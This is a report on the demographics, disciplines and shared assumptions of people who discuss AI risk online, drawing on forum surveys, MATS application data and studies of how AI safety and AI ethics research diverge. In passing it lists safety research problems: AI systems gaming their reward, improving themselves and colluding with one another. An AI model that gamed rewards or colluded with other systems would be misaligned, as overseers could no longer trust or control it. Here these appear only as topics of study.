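# Who takes part in online AI risk discussion, and how their shared assumptions shape it

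## Where is AI risk discussed online, and what would make the discussion narrow?

Discussion of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) developed largely online. From 2009 onwards, the main public places for it were a few web forums and the blogs and newsletters around them, where people argued about whether machines smarter than humans might escape human control, how soon, and what anyone could do about it. There were few participants, and many were similar in age, sex, education and outlook. Their ideas have since reached AI companies and governments, so whether that similarity affected their conclusions matters to people outside the forums too.

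An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, such as one in which people survive under a tyranny they can never remove. *AI safety* is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI. The people who work on it worry mostly about misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend), misuse, and loss of human control.

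### The forums and their surroundings

LessWrong is the oldest of the forums. In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and the economist Robin Hanson began writing on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about correcting errors in one's own thinking. Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, and added about 700 earlier posts, known as the Sequences, which regulars still expect newcomers to know. The site's official subject was human rationality, meaning habits of thought that lead to true beliefs and good decisions.

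Even so, AI was part of LessWrong's purpose from the start. The site's lead moderator writes in *New User's Guide to LessWrong* that one of Yudkowsky's "ulterior motives" was to help people think about AI. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky had tried to work on AI safety directly, made less progress than he had hoped, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills the work required, partly to find and train more researchers. The people who gathered on LessWrong, on related blogs and at local meetups make up the *rationalist community*, which is devoted to improving reasoning and has been concerned with AI risk since its founding.

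Activity on LessWrong peaked between 2011 and 2013, then several of its best-known writers left for their own blogs. By 2016 some users had declared the site dead. A team led by Oliver Habryka took it over in 2017 and rebuilt it. According to *A brief history of LessWrong*, the site had never had full-time developers before. That team is now a nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, which reported in December 2025 that almost twice as many people had visited that year as in previous years and that the volume of new posts had more than tripled. But much of the new material broke the site's rules on AI-generated text, so the increase in posts is a poor measure of how many more people are taking part.

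Lightcone also runs the AI Alignment Forum, which opened in October 2018 and replaced a smaller site from about 2015. *Alignment* is the technical problem of getting powerful AI systems to act in accordance with human values, and the forum exists to give researchers working on it one place to talk. It shares a database with LessWrong. Anyone may read the forum, but only some members can post without review. The forum's question-and-answer page, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, put their number at 50 to 100 in 2021, by which time several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts.

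The EA Forum covers a broader range of topics, with posts on malaria, farmed animals and charity evaluation alongside those on AI. *Effective altruism* (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It took its name in 2011 and is now a main source of people and money for AI safety. The forum opened in 2014 with material from an older group blog. *Effective Altruism Forum*, an entry in the site's own encyclopedia, lists the Centre for Effective Altruism as its backer. Many members connect AI to the other causes through *longtermism*, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. If people not yet born matter, and there could be vastly more of them than are alive today, then even a small reduction in the chance of extinction may do more good than almost anything else a donor could fund. Many effective altruists reject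 that argument, or care about AI because they expect it to be dangerous within their own lifetimes.

Outside the forums, AI risk is discussed more loosely in newsletters and on social media. The most widely read newsletter is probably Astral Codex Ten, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, an early LessWrong contributor who started its predecessor in 2013. *ACX Survey Results 2025* drew on responses from 5,975 readers, and the newsletter has an unofficial subreddit, a chat server and meetups around the world. Much of the fastest argument takes place on X, formerly Twitter. Adam Gleave, who founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI, told the newsletter Transformer that people have usually seen the big machine learning papers on X before the conference opens.

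The online discussion of AI risk has no clear boundary. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes LessWrong as one of many hubs in a wider network of people preoccupied with runaway AI, including accelerationists, who want the technology to arrive faster. Anyone measuring "the community" has to decide who belongs to it, and surveys differ in where they draw the line.

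### The neighbours in AI ethics

Many people who study harm from AI rarely appear on these forums. *AI ethics* is research on harms that AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions. It has its own conferences and intellectual origins. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose worries about superintelligent machines later researchers turned into engineering problems. The paper traces AI ethics to critical theory, the social study of science and technology, and applied ethics.

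AI safety and AI ethics researchers can interpret the same failure differently. Suppose a bank's software turns down applicants from one poor district. A safety researcher would tend to say that the designers gave the system the wrong objective, and ask how to specify a better one. An ethics researcher would more likely ask who chose the objective, whose past treatment the data recorded, and to whom a rejected applicant can appeal. This contrast is slightly exaggerated, since both fields work on making opaque models understandable and want people to be able to supervise complex systems. Still, a count of who posts on LessWrong would leave out people who think seriously about the dangers of AI. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) finds that the two camps argue with each other on X, at academic conferences, in preprints and through public wagers.

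### Three kinds of narrowness

Critics who call the forums narrow may mean any of several things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

*Demographic narrowness* is the under-representation of some groups by gender, race, age, class or country, relative to a stated comparison population. *Disciplinary narrowness* is dependence on a few fields of study, here mainly computer science, mathematics and analytic philosophy. *Narrowness of assumptions*, which is harder to measure, exists when members take the same things for granted before an argument starts, for example that AI far more capable than any human is coming fairly soon, or that a careful person states beliefs as numerical probabilities. The new user's guide to LessWrong recommends using probabilities, such as "a 1% chance or lower" instead of "extremely unlikely".

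A discussion can include many kinds of people and still be narrow if they share the same assumptions. Matt Clifford, who helped to prepare Britain's 2023 AI summit, travelled to China beforehand to meet officials, companies and academics. He later said on a podcast, in remarks reprinted by Lightcone Infrastructure, that the risks the Chinese side wanted to discuss were extremely similar to those listed in a typical LessWrong or EA Forum post. Staff at the Beijing Academy of AI talked about AI systems that copy themselves and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in much the same words as the forum posts. The participants were far more mixed by nationality than those in any discussion on the forums, but they used almost the same categories of risk.

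Clifford did not know how much of the similarity came from the forums. It might have come from years of informal meetings between Western and Chinese experts, or from both sides noticing the same dangers in the same technology. Agreement doesn't prove that a group is wrong, but shared assumptions can lead to *correlated error*, in which many people make the same mistake because they rely on the same information, methods or premises. Such a mistake is hard to spot from inside the group because the colleagues who might check for it have made it too.

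The distinction also matters when choosing remedies. Recruiting more women from the same few computer science departments will change an organisation's demographic make-up, but perhaps nothing else. An organisation may also widen its range of disciplines without changing its assumptions, for example by hiring a historian and an anthropologist who have both spent ten years on LessWrong.

### Taking part and having influence

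Most people who use a forum never write on it. Alexander reports in *2011 Survey Results* that 1,090 people answered that year's LessWrong survey. Of these, 165 had no karma (the points that users award each other for posts and comments) and 406 skipped the question, so Alexander could show that only 519 of them, fewer than half, had posted. A survey of "LessWrong users" is therefore largely a survey of readers, who may differ from the people whose arguments they read.

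Some writers also get far more attention than others. Matt Brooks collected all the EA Forum's posts and comments from 2024 and 2025 and ranked the authors by PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. Each comment counted as a link from the commenter to the author of the post, and links from people who drew many comments counted for more. One prolific author scored 8.9 times as high as the author in 37th place. The staff member who ran the site until 2026 wrote in *Moving on from the EA Forum* that the forum's value depended on a steady supply of good posts, mostly from a small group of strong contributors.

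Open Philanthropy, the best-known funder in effective altruism, since renamed Coefficient Giving, ranked 37th among authors. Forum activity alone would place it far below several hobbyists in influence, but Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that it has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Paid researchers fall somewhere between funders and hobbyists. They decide which problems get studied, and they may post often or never.

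The make-up of each group, whether readers, writers or funders, therefore needs its own evidence. A forum could have readers in a hundred countries while a few dozen people in Berkeley, London and Oxford write most of its posts and a handful of grantmakers decide which ideas people are paid to work on. Or funders could deliberately support people the forum's regulars have never heard of. The available surveys describe readers much better than they describe funders.

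### Narrow compared with whom?

No group is narrow in itself. Someone has to say what it ought to resemble, and the candidates give quite different verdicts.

Imagine a forum on which four members in five are men and most have studied computer science. Against the general public it looks extraordinarily lopsided. Against AI researchers it looks close to ordinary, since that profession is also mostly male and mostly trained in computer science. Against the people whom an AI catastrophe would affect, who are more or less everyone alive, the lack of members from Asia and Africa would stand out more than the shortage of women. (A longtermist would add future generations to the affected population, and nobody can survey them.)

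The right comparison group depends on the complaint. If the complaint is that the forum turns away qualified people, AI researchers are a reasonable comparison group, though using them does not account for whatever kept women out of the profession. If the complaint is that a few people are deciding a question for everyone, the only suitable comparison group is the population affected.

Whether the discussion counts as narrow can also depend on the kind of narrowness being measured, even when the comparison group stays the same. AI researchers may have similar degrees to forum members and still think differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. (P(doom) is the forums' slang for a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.) Only 47% said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well,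 and academics and people from industry had rarely heard of the field's more theoretical terms. The sample is small, but it suggests that forum members differ from the rest of the AI profession less in their degrees than in what they have read since.

Even when a survey comparison covers the right population, differences in question wording can make it misleading. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares the answers of Astral Codex Ten readers with those from a long-running survey of the American public. The readers at first appeared less worried about AI, but the national survey had asked about AI taking people's jobs, while the newsletter had asked about existential risk. The post also treats the newsletter's readers as a fair approximation of the whole rationalist community. That may well be true, but the post makes this assumption mainly to get a larger sample.

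### The forums in a larger debate

By late 2026, legislators, churches, the United Nations and ordinary voters also argue about AI risk, and most of them have never visited LessWrong. In an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Lightcone Infrastructure claimed that the vast majority of public thinking on existential risk from AI, especially before 2022, had taken place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Lightcone had an incentive to say so because it was asking for donations, but the claim is believable for those years. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", which left few other places to discuss it.

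The forums still have influence through people, money and words. Many prominent safety researchers say Yudkowsky's writing led them to enter the field. Paul Christiano, a notable LessWrong contributor, worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, and later headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The main funders of AI safety come from effective altruism and often know the researchers personally. Lightcone Infrastructure goes further and says that LessWrong's ideas have heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. This claim is harder to check because "influenced" could mean anything from a change of strategy to a few borrowed phrases.

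The borrowed phrases may matter more than they seem to, because an official who learns to sort AI risks into the forums' categories also adopts a view of which dangers belong on the list, perhaps without reading any of the posts. A 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues described the AI safety field as an *epistemic community*, a group that shares values and methods for deciding what counts as knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their findings and identifies close networks and shared jargon among the sources of the group's power, along with an influence on policy out of proportion to its size.

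Some of the material now reaches a mass audience directly. A small forecasting group and Scott Alexander wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, and Lightcone built its website. By Lightcone's count, it had more than nine million views by the end of that year, and the US vice president had read it. Almost none of those readers will appear in a survey of LessWrong's users.

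## Who takes part, by gender, race, age, country and politics?

The people who answer surveys of the AI risk forums are mostly White men in their twenties and thirties. Most have a degree and few are conservatives. This pattern appears in all the recent surveys, but the size of the majorities varies a good deal. Women make up about a quarter of effective altruist respondents and about an eighth of LessWrong respondents.

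### The surveys

LessWrong's users have held a census, on and off, since 2009. Its current organiser works on rationalist meetups, not for the site. The latest published results are from the round that opened in December 2024, which drew 279 responses. Another round ran from December 2025 into January 2026. The organiser planned to publish an analysis at the end of January, but *Surveys*, LessWrong's index of such posts, listed none as of mid-February. Because the 2024 sample is so small, the 2023 round, with 558 responses, is still useful alongside it.

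The Astral Codex Ten survey of early 2025 had more than twenty times as many respondents as the 2024 census, and about 5,500 of them agreed to let Alexander publish their answers. The LessWrong census organiser used this round for the comparison with the American General Social Survey.

The 2024 EA Survey, the most recent with published results, had 2,078 participants. It covers the whole effective altruism movement, including people who rarely think about AI.

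Only one of the surveys targeted researchers. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, described it in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024). The company recruited about 125 alignment researchers and, for comparison, about 250 effective altruists, nearly all through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. It donated $40 to charity for each eligible respondent.

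| Survey | Responses | Women | White | Age | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong census, December 2024 | 279 | 12% | 78% | median 31 | 5% conservative |
| Astral Codex Ten, early 2025 | 5,975 | 12% | 87% | mean 38 | 10% Republican |
| EA Survey, 2024 | 2,078 | 26% | 75% | median 31 | 4.5% right-leaning |
| AE Studio, alignment researchers, 2024 | about 125 | about 10% | – | most under 30 | 4 people |

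The columns are not fully comparable. Astral Codex Ten's figure for women refers to sex and the EA Survey's to gender, and "conservative", "Republican" and "right-leaning" come from three different questions.

### Gender

The LessWrong census asks about both sex and gender. In the 2024 round, 8.4% of respondents gave their sex at birth as female, while 11.7% were women by gender (18 cisgender and 14 transgender). The 2023 share of women by gender was higher, at about 15.5%, but the drop is weak evidence of a real change because the 2024 sample included only 32 women. Chance alone would produce a gap that size about one time in seven.

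Effective altruism is more mixed by gender. Men were 68.8% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey, women 26.3%, and people who were non-binary or described themselves in another way 4.9%. The share of women rose from 22.5% in 2014 to 29.8% in 2018 and has fluctuated by a few points since. Women make up a larger share of people who joined recently than of those who joined early. Recruitment may have become more even, or women may leave sooner, in which case the early cohorts once had more of them.

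AE Studio found the widest gender gap, with almost nine men for every woman among the alignment researchers it surveyed. The ratio was roughly two to one in its other survey, of effective altruists. If these samples are representative, women were much scarcer in technical alignment work than in effective altruism as a whole.

Computer science is short of women too, and whether AI safety is even shorter of them depends on which part of that field it is compared with. CalMatters (2025) reported that women earned about 23% of computer science bachelor's degrees at California's four-year colleges in 2022–23, up from nearly 16% in 2009–10. The share is no better at the doctoral level. WIA Report's *The Large Gender Gap in Doctoral Awards in Specific Disciplines* (2024) reported that women earned 23.1% of American doctorates in computer science in 2023 and 20.4% of those in artificial intelligence.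 The AI figure varies from year to year because so few people take the degree. It was 17.3% in 2024, or 51 doctorates out of 295, according to WomenTech Network's *Women in AI Statistics 2026* (2026).

Women's share is higher in employment figures. The same compilation puts women at 34.3% of all AI professionals in the United States, a broad category. Women were 26% of the people American employers hired into AI roles in 2025, compared with 50% for jobs outside AI. But they were only 18% of those hired as "member of technical staff", the title many AI companies give to the people who build the models. That title is probably the closest match to an alignment researcher. CIO Dive reported that, in LinkedIn's data, the gap between AI jobs and other jobs is wider at executive level.

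Women make up between 17% and 34% of the AI field. Their share in the EA Survey is well within that range, but their share among readers of LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten is below it, as it was among AE Studio's researchers in 2024. The forums therefore seem to have a smaller share of women than the profession, though this gap is far smaller than the one between the forums and the public.

### Who applies and who gets in: the case of MATS

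Application records can partly show the stage at which women become underrepresented, which surveys of a community cannot. One research fellowship has published its application records.

MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, places new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In a May 2026 analysis of its selection process, MATS (2026) reported that about 2,200 people applied for its tenth cohort, in the summer of 2026, and about 120 received offers. Each research group had previously reviewed mostly its own applicants, but MATS centralized the early stages of review for this cohort. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short, further automated grading ranked the rest, and mentors then chose among roughly 600.

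MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives the number of men and women who completed an application and the number who passed the mentors' bar, meaning roughly that mentors judged them good enough to take on.

| Cohort | Men applying | Men passing | Women applying | Women passing | Women among applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 377 | 8.2% | 126 | 11.1% | 24.4% |
| 8 | 597 | 7.0% | 228 | 5.3% | 27.0% |
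| 9 | 484 | 9.3% | 205 | 10.2% | 29.3% |
| 10 | 918 | 8.3% | 430 | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| All four | 2,376 | 8.2% | 989 | 7.8% | 28.8% |

(The last column also counts the 70 non-binary applicants in its total, of whom seven passed.)

Over the four cohorts, 194 men and 77 women passed. Nearly all of this imbalance already existed among the applicants, since the pass rates were similar, at about 8.2% for men and 7.8% for women. If women had passed at the men's rate, about 81 would have passed, and men would still have outnumbered them by well over two to one.

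Women did better than men in two of the cohorts and worse in the other two, as would tend to happen by chance if there were no real difference. But the combined data would also fit a true gap of up to 2.4 percentage points in men's favour, or 1.6 in women's, and 2.4 points is a lot when only about 8% of applicants pass.

The records are also incomplete. MATS counted 2,203 separate applicants to cohort 10, but its gender table covers only 1,373. The other 830 either did not finish the application or did not give a gender, so if women abandoned the form more often than men, the table would not show it. For cohorts 7 and 8, MATS did not have the mentors' verdicts and used a substitute measure. Leaving out those two cohorts changes little. In cohorts 9 and 10, 8.6% of men and 8.0% of women passed.

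Pooling all the research areas could also hide differences. Among 719 applicants to two earlier MATS programmes, women were more likely than men to be interested in AI governance and less likely to be interested in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its answers. If mentors in one area accept a larger share of applicants than mentors in another, women and men could have equal acceptance rates overall even if mentors within each area treat them unequally, or different rates even if mentors treat them equally.

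These records leave out people who were discouraged before they applied, such as a student who found the forums unpleasant and went into medical statistics. Such discouragement can make selection look fairer than it is. If only the most determined women apply, they should pass more often than men, so an equal pass rate would suggest that someone was holding them to a higher standard. The data neither show that this happened nor rule it out.

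Still, women were 31% of cohort 10 applicants who gave a gender, which is above their share of computer science degrees and of new AI hires. This may be partly because MATS also takes people for policy and governance work, where candidates are less likely to be programmers. At the point of entry, AI safety in 2026 does not look more male than the rest of AI. AE Studio's nine-to-one ratio is two years older and includes many people who were already established, so both figures could be right.

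### Race and country

Of the 271 people who answered the race question in the 2024 LessWrong census, 211 were non-Hispanic White, 23 were East or South Asian and four were Black. The EA Survey's respondents were 75% White, down from 83.4% in 2018, and 10.3% Asian.

Astral Codex Ten's readers were 86.8% White and 0.6% Black, compared with 70.3% and 17.6% in the General Social Survey. The real difference for Whites is probably larger, because the newsletter's question specified "non-Hispanic" and the national survey's did not. But the newsletter has readers all over the world, and the American public is a poor comparison for those outside the United States. The national figures are also a bit rough. Women made up 55% of that sample, which suggests that the comparison used the raw answers without the usual statistical weights.

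A comparison with the AI profession would be more informative, but good figures on race are harder to find than figures on gender, though nationality gives some indication. In its 2025 survey of North American departments, the Computing Research Association counted 29,071 international applications to computing doctorates and 6,419 domestic ones. One person may send several applications and many will fail, so the share of researchers from abroad may differ from the four in five applications that were international. Still, the figures suggest that the field draws on a much more international pool than the forums do.

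About half of LessWrong's survey respondents live in the United States (49.3% in 2024 and 49.6% in 2023). Together with those in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, they make up more than two thirds of the sample. Most of the rest live in Europe. India had three respondents, the same number as Denmark. No country in Africa, Latin America or East Asia had enough respondents for the organiser to list it separately.

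Some of this reflects where AI work is done. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But that doesn't explain why East Asia is nearly absent, since much AI research happens there too. Language is part of the reason. The forums and surveys are all in English, so these numbers would miss researchers who discuss the same dangers in Chinese.

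In the EA Survey, London's share of respondents has stayed fairly high over the years, the San Francisco Bay Area's has fallen somewhat, and Washington's has mostly risen, perhaps because more people have gone into policy. The survey's analysts warn against reading too much into these changes, because a city appears to grow when a local organiser pushes members to respond.

### Age, education and class

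The median respondent was 31 in both the LessWrong census and the EA Survey. Most of AE Studio's alignment researchers were under 30. Astral Codex Ten's readers are older, with a mean age of 37.6. Their median appears as 40 in the comparison only because Astral Codex Ten rounded ages to the nearest ten years before releasing the data. The adults in the General Social Survey had a mean age of 50.

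Effective altruists are getting older. Their median age was 25 in 2014 and has risen since, partly because existing members have aged. Newcomers are also older. People who got involved early did so at about 25 on average, and recent recruits at about 28. Effective altruism no longer spreads mainly among undergraduates, if it ever did, since fewer than a quarter of respondents in 2024 were students.

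Nearly nine in ten of Astral Codex Ten's readers have at least a bachelor's degree, and half have a postgraduate or professional one. In the national survey the figures were 36% and 14%. The share with at least a bachelor's is lower among LessWrong's respondents, at about 70%, partly because 19% were still students.

The best evidence on university background comes from the EA Survey, in which 1,652 people named at least one university they had attended. Almost 30% had attended one ranked in the world's top 25, and almost 80% one in the top 200. Oxford was the most common, followed by Cambridge and Harvard. Effective altruist groups have put a lot of effort into recruiting at those universities, which partly explains why they appear so often.

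The published results contain very little on family background or wealth, and a degree from Oxford is a poor guide to what someone's parents did for a living, so it is hard to judge participants' class. In the 2024 LessWrong census, eight of the 275 people who described their work called themselves independently wealthy, but this is weak evidence about the wealth of the whole group.

One reader of the 2024 EA survey results asked the survey team to add questions on income and financial security. The reader said that the movement usually advises people to take career risks and give away a good part of their salary, and that a newcomer would want to know whether the people giving this advice have savings to fall back on. The team agreed that the questions would be interesting.

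### Politics and religion

Most of these samples have fewer conservatives than women. In the EA Survey, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% chose libertarian. Libertarians were much more common among LessWrong's 2024 respondents, who were 36.4% liberal, 27.5% libertarian and 17.8% social democrat, with 13 conservatives among 258 people. In AE Studio's samples, about 55% of alignment researchers were progressive, compared with about 80% of effective altruists, but only four of the researchers and two of the effective altruists called themselves conservative.

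Among Astral Codex Ten's readers, 65% leaned Democratic and 10% Republican. In the General Social Survey, the parties were almost level, at 28% Democratic and 26% Republican, with 44% independent. The two surveys' party figures are hard to compare because few of the newsletter's readers chose "independent" and many chose "other". A cruder sign of the imbalance is that only 7.4% of the readers viewed Donald Trump favourably a few weeks after Americans voted him back into office.

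The same comparison includes a chart of left–right views, but it is unreliable. The newsletter used a ten-point scale and the national survey a seven-point one, so the organiser ranked the newsletter's readers against each other and spread those ranks along the national scale. This method always places the middle reader near the middle of American opinion, whatever the readers' actual politics. The organiser got the idea from a language model and called it statistically unsound.

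Effective altruists seem to have moved slightly towards the centre. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of survey respondents who chose "left" fell and the share who chose "centre-left" rose. One reader suspected that left-wingers had quit the movement after its scandals, and the survey team checked by tracking individuals between the two rounds. The team could not find 77% of the 2022 left in the 2024 data, but the figures were similar for the centre-left (73%) and the centre (74%). Of the 228 people who had been on the left and returned, 27% now called themselves centre-left, so at least some of the shift came from people changing their views or the label they chose.

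The forums differ from the American public more on religion than on almost anything else in the data. About 77% of Astral Codex Ten's readers are atheist or agnostic, while about 73% of Americans in the national survey profess a religion. About 9% of respondents to the LessWrong census were theists of any kind.

This report has no equivalent survey of AI researchers' politics or religion. Academics and programmers in rich countries may well be nearly as secular and left-leaning as people in AI safety. People in AI safety clearly differ from the public, but how much of that difference is specific to the field is unknown.

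### Who answers, and who writes

All four surveys are *self-selected*, meaning the sample is whoever sees the link and chooses to answer. There is no list of all rationalists or effective altruists to sample from, so nobody can say what share of them responded or how the others differ. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, an analysis of the 2020 EA data, lists high non-response first among the difficulties it describes. The team that wrote up the 2024 round suspected that people only loosely connected to the movement were the least likely to take part.

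For example, a forum might have 800 men and 200 women. If one man in five fills in the survey but only one woman in ten, the organiser will receive 160 responses from men and 20 from women and will report that the forum is 11% female, when it is actually 20%. If the forum were ten times bigger, the estimate would be more precise but no closer to the truth. There is no evidence either way on whether women on LessWrong are half as likely as men to answer.

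Turnout for the LessWrong census can depend heavily on how much time the organiser has to advertise it. The census drew 3,083 responses in 2016, 61 in 2020, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. The organiser attributed the 2024 fall to a busy December that left less time for advertising. That year, 52% of respondents had taken an earlier census, compared with 31% in 2023. The rise in median age from 29 to 31 between those two rounds may therefore reflect who saw the announcement more than who uses the site.

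The samples also overlap. *2022 Survey Results*, the write-up of that year's LessWrong census, reports that 88 of the 186 respondents had also taken that year's Astral Codex Ten survey. Both surveys found that about 12% of respondents were women, but because they counted some of the same people, this agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the samples were separate.

Two surveys of effective altruists in the same year gave somewhat different results. AE Studio's sample was about two to one male and 80% progressive, while the EA Survey's was 2.6 to one male and 70% left-leaning. The differences are not enormous and the questions were not identical, but it is reasonable to expect an error of ten points from this kind of survey. AE Studio also surveyed researchers, and a reader who had started that questionnaire and given up guessed that it had attracted mainly junior people with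 spare time. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the researchers had funding for their work and that they included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. That is a fair answer to the charge that they were hobbyists, but it does not show that the 125 volunteers were a representative sample.

Some respondents also skip questions. Of the EA Survey's 2,078 respondents, 1,916 gave a gender, and Ballan's analysis of the answers on causes, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, covered roughly 1,850. In the LessWrong census, only 66 of 279 people reported an IQ score. Their average was 137, but people with a score of 100 were probably less likely to report it.

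Even a perfect survey of the forums' users would mix writers with the many people who only read. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 42% of respondents had never written anything on the site, and 35% had published a post. The median respondent had 20 karma points, while the mean was 935, because a small number of people had earned thousands. The percentages for gender, race and country count each respondent once, so a new user counts as much as a widely read author.

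Readers and writers can differ a lot. Whenever the newsletter Astral Codex Ten covered crime, the comments filled up with demands for harsher punishment. But when Scott Alexander surveyed the whole readership, 86% wanted no jail time for a first shoplifting offence, so the comments were a poor guide to what readers thought. In AI risk discussion, surveys of readers are used in place of data on the writers, and they could mislead just as easily.

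A small study could close this gap. Brooks's ranking of EA Forum authors already lists the people who draw the most discussion there, and researchers could easily make a similar list for LessWrong from public karma scores. Emailing a few dozen people at the top of these lists would reveal more about who shapes the argument than surveying another thousand readers.

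## Which academic disciplines are represented?

Published research on AI safety is mostly computer science. AI ethics includes more law, philosophy and social science, although a good deal of it is technical too. Researchers in both fields present at many of the same conferences, but specialists in one seldom write papers with specialists in the other. They also look for different harms and use different methods.

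Nearly all of this evidence comes from studies of research papers. These studies cover professional AI risk researchers better than the forum surveys do, but they leave out what those researchers post on the forums.

### How safety and ethics became rivals

Roytburg and Miller credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, with turning early worries about superintelligent machines into a technical research agenda. It listed five problems: avoiding harmful side effects, stopping a system from gaming its reward, supervising more work than people can check, letting a system explore without doing damage, and keeping it reliable when conditions differ from its training. Computer scientists could work on these problems without taking a position on human extinction.

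AI ethics research grew out of tests of products already in use. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial software for classifying faces made the most errors on darker-skinned women. A year later Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a health-care algorithm was passing over Black patients who needed extra help. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro 2026) traces the field to studies like these and to the conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which gave it an institutional home.

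The two fields had been at odds for years before many outsiders noticed. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) begins its account with an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published in March 2023. The letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Several ethics researchers attacked it for dwelling on speculative dangers while the industry was already harming people.

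By then, ethics researchers were describing safety as a closed group from a few elite universities whose members put probabilities on catastrophes without evidence. Safety researchers objected that their critics offered insults instead of arguments, for example by calling large language models "spicy autocorrect".

Bristow and colleagues think much of this comes from a factual disagreement. People in safety generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build AI agents that nobody can control, while people in ethics put the chance close to zero for the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in values. Safety researchers tend to aim to protect the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already badly off. Bristow and colleagues present these descriptions as stereotypes, and warn that many researchers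 fit neither and that the two sides support many of the same policies.

*On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026) attributes the sense of conflict to the idea that the two fields compete for a fixed pool of attention and resources, and describes it as mostly a misunderstanding. Whether or not talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, people who believe it does have an obvious reason to treat AI safety as a rival.

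### What each field counts as harm and as evidence

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. No conference publishes only peer-reviewed AI safety research, so the safety papers came from an earlier review and from the websites of AI companies, research groups and individual researchers. One of them then read every abstract in random order and assigned each up to three kinds of risk and up to three kinds of remedy.

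Bias in automated decisions was the most common risk discussed in the ethics papers. The safety papers dealt most often with systems whose designers had chosen a poor model or a misleading test, and with the difficulty of seeing how a system reaches its answers. Only ethics researchers wrote much about people who cannot appeal an automated decision or about software that manages workers, while only safety researchers wrote much about AI systems that improve themselves or collude with each other.

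Ethics and safety researchers also use different methods. Ethics researchers often use participatory methods, in which the people affected by a system help to design or judge it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost no use of these methods in safety research. Safety researchers monitor models by reading the models' written reasoning, a method absent from the ethics papers.

AI ethics and AI safety both try to explain how AI systems reach their outputs, but they may do so for different reasons. In ethics, the explanation is largely for the people a system affects, who need it to contest a decision or to hold someone responsible after a failure. Safety researchers want it so they can find faults before anything fails.

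The AI safety and AI ethics literatures may be growing more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared abstracts using a program that represents each one as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. By this measure the fields have moved closer over the years, mostly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. But the method can't fully separate a change of subject from a change of style, and researchers now write with the help of language models, which tend to make scientific prose sound the same.

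### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation through joint authorship. They started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "predictive policing", and found 11,831 papers. Many were irrelevant, so they used a language model to read each title and abstract and discard papers with a different main subject, which left 6,442.

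Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to label the papers. Papers that matched only safety keywords were labeled safety (2,874), those that matched only ethics keywords were labeled ethics (2,959), and those that matched both were labeled mixed (609). They labeled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers. They then built a network linking people who had written a paper together. They left out everyone with only one paper in the collection, which reduced the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564.

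The main result is a figure for *homophily*, the share of ties in a network that link people of the same kind. Suppose safety and ethics researchers have written 20 papers, each with two authors. Nine papers have two safety researchers, seven have two ethics researchers, and four have one of each. Sixteen of the 20 papers link people from the same field, so homophily is 80%.

That figure means little unless it is compared with chance. The 20 papers have 40 author places, 22 (55%) filled by safety researchers and 18 (45%) by ethics researchers. If people chose partners without regard to field, both authors would come from safety about 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55) and both from ethics about 20% of the time (0.45 × 0.45). Random mixing would therefore give a homophily of about 50%, or ten of the 20 papers. In fact, 16 papers pair authors from the same field, which shows that researchers strongly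 prefer their own field, or at least lack contact with the other.

Homophily in the real network was 83.1%. The fields were balanced about as they were in the example, so random mixing would have given about 51%.

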